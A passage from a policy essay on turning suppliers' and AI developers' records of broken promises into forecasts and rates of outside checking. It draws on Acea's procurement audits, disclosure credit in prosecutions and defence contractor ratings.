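Suppliers improved most on the requirements with the heaviest weights, so they were partly trying to raise their scores. But the benefits extended beyond the rated requirements. Blackouts became rarer and shorter than at comparable utilities, while Acea's water service, which had no such ratings, did not improve. Andreyanov and colleagues found that these improvements added almost nothing to the prices Acea paid.

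Acea dropped the new auctions in 2011, after about a year, because suppliers strongly opposed them and their legality was in doubt. Compliance stayed near 90% until the data ended in 2017. Some of the suppliers' investments in quality may have been hard to reverse. Acea also continued its audits and could now suspend work if they revealed serious problems. The study therefore does not show that suppliers would have behaved as well if the audits had stopped.

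The same improvement made the index less useful for telling suppliers apart. Under Acea's formula, a supplier with an index of 0.9 could beat a rival at 0.5 even if the rival cut its price by 13 percentage points more. Once the rival's index rose to 0.85, the better supplier's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful suppliers passed 40% of checks before the announcement and careless ones passed 10%. Careful suppliers were then four times as likely to pass, which gives a pass a likelihood ratio of 4. If the rates rose to 95% and 85% afterwards, that ratio would fall to 1.12, and it would take about a dozen passes to provide as much evidence as one did before. A failure would become more informative, because careful suppliers would go from being two-thirds as likely to fail as careless ones to one-third as likely.

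The early audits were the best evidence of how suppliers behaved when they expected no consequences. Observers are unlikely to get such evidence from AI developers again, because the companies know that several organisations now publish scores. Those scores may influence a developer's disclosures more in 2026 than they did in 2023. This is good for the public, but it makes a recent high score weaker evidence of whether the developer will keep promises that nobody scores.

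### Objections to scoring

A score based on self-reports can penalize firms for reporting honestly. The Regulatory Review argues that because OSHA relied on self-reported injuries, it visited many fully compliant firms, or "sheep in wolves' clothing", and missed dangerous firms that reported few injuries. An AI developer that publishes an embarrassing incident faces the same problem if its rivals don't disclose theirs.

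Prosecutors deal with this by giving credit for disclosure. They must take account of a company's prompt reports of its own misconduct, past or present. If a company buys a business, discovers the business's offences in checks before or after the purchase, and then reports and corrects them, prosecutors can disregard those offences when they weigh the buyer's record. A company generally gets credit only for telling the department something the department did not already know, so reporting misconduct the day before a newspaper reveals it may not be enough.

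Acea avoided the problem of companies hiding breaches by collecting the information itself. If outside auditors check a random sample of every developer's promises, a developer cannot improve its score by hiding breaches. Where only the company's own reports exist, a scorer can separately record breaches the company disclosed and breaches someone else discovered, and treat the discovered ones as worse.

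The objection that scoring rewards companies for promising little is harder to answer. It matters less in procurement because the buyer largely decides what the contract requires, so a contractor cannot improve its rating by choosing easier requirements. A government buying AI models could likewise write the same safety requirements into every developer's contract, but the objection would still apply to promises that developers write for themselves.

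Procurement rules offer a partial answer for developers with no record. Since a rule in the Federal Register (1995), agencies have given companies without a record a neutral rating. A developer that has promised nothing should likewise get a neutral rating instead of credit for a spotless record. In 2025 the House and Senate versions of the annual defence bill proposed to replace the Pentagon's contractor ratings with a "negative-only" system, ExecutiveGov reports. Depending on how officials used the results, that system could have the same flaw as logs of violations, which count failures without showing how many obligations a company had.

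Established companies may also benefit unfairly, since only they can have a good record. Acea calculated an index only for suppliers with at least seven audits in the past year, and gave other bidders the average index in that auction. A newcomer could compete on equal terms with a typical supplier, though not with the best. Congress has made a similar allowance for defence contracts. Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* explains that the Pentagon must issue guidance on accepting references from commercial work, and on judging bidders by other means when a project has little precedent.

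Under these allowances, a supplier with a below-average score would do better with no score, so its owners might close it and start another company. The Justice Department's guidance addresses this by including a question about whether related companies share managers. Someone judging a new AI developer could likewise consider what its founders did at their previous company, but give it less weight because the founders may not have made the decisions there.

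Neutral ratings are also hard to use in a yes-or-no decision. When an agency only decides whether each bidder's record is acceptable, it has no obvious way to treat a bidder with no record. The Government Accountability Office acknowledged this difficulty in a decision quoted by Wifcon. The difficulty is one reason to use a record to decide how closely to check a company, and not only whether to deal with it.

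### Turning a record into an amount of checking

A hypothetical AI developer has broken two promises. Two years ago it promised a safety report within 30 days of releasing a model and published it ten weeks late. Three months ago it released another model without the outside test results it had promised to publish first. A government department now wants to use the developer's next model, and the developer has again promised to publish outside test results before release.

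| Factor | Late report, two years ago | Missing test results, three months ago |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Old for a fast-changing company | Recent |
| Similarity to the new promise | Fairly close: safety evidence due around a launch | The same promise |
| Seriousness | The evidence arrived, though late | The public had no outside evidence at launch |
| Management | The same chief executive | The same chief executive |
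| Source | The company announced the delay | A journalist discovered the omission |
| Context | Two competitors were also late that year | Competitors published on time |

The developer's record has worsened, from publishing late to not publishing. Nearly every factor gives the recent breach more weight. The older failure still matters because it suggests that the recent one was not an isolated accident and that the developer regularly puts launches ahead of publishing evidence.

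The department might count the recent breach as one full observation and the late report as half of one. These weights are judgements, and other choices could be reasonable. Starting from the Beta(6,4) distribution used earlier, the forecast probability that the developer will keep the new promise is 6/11.5, or 0.52, compared with 0.60 for a developer with no record. If the developer had since replaced its chief executive and the managers responsible for launches, the department might halve both weights, which would raise the probability to 0.56.

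A forecast of 0.52 gives the department little basis for accepting or rejecting the developer. If it rejects the developer, it may have to choose among two or three others that have failures of their own. If it accepts the developer without conditions, it has a nearly even chance of getting a model without the promised evidence. It could instead pay outsiders to check whether the tests took place and what the results were.

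Suppose the department will accept at most a 20% chance of a breach that nobody catches, and that a check always reveals one. The chance of an uncaught breach is the chance of a breach multiplied by the chance of no check, so the department needs to check with probability

1 − 0.20 / (1 − forecast).

| Developer | Forecast | Share of promises to check |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 0.60 | 50% |
| Two failures, but new management | 0.56 | 55% |
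| Two failures, same management | 0.52 | 58% |
| Two failures, both counted in full in the two-type calculation | 0.31 | 71% |

The developer's record somewhat raises the amount of checking needed, but the department's tolerance for risk matters more. If the department could accept only a 1% chance of an uncaught breach, perhaps because the model would help to run a power grid, it would have to check at least 97% of the promises of every developer in the table. Outsiders should check nearly all promises that could prevent a catastrophe, almost regardless of the developer's record.

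The department could write much of this into the contract, as states write more precise terms into alliances with unreliable partners. It could require access for outside testers, delay payment until they confirm the results, and keep the right to switch to another model. Industrial sites under close inspection were more likely to keep promises to police themselves, so the checks may improve the developer's conduct as well as reveal it.

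Harrington's model is a reason to give the developer a way back to lighter checking, such as passing checks on its next three launches. The department should not treat three passes as proof that the developer has changed, because the developer knew it would be checked. Afterwards, the department should keep checking some of the developer's promises at random. It should do the same for developers with clean records, or it would find breaches mainly at the companies it already distrusts.
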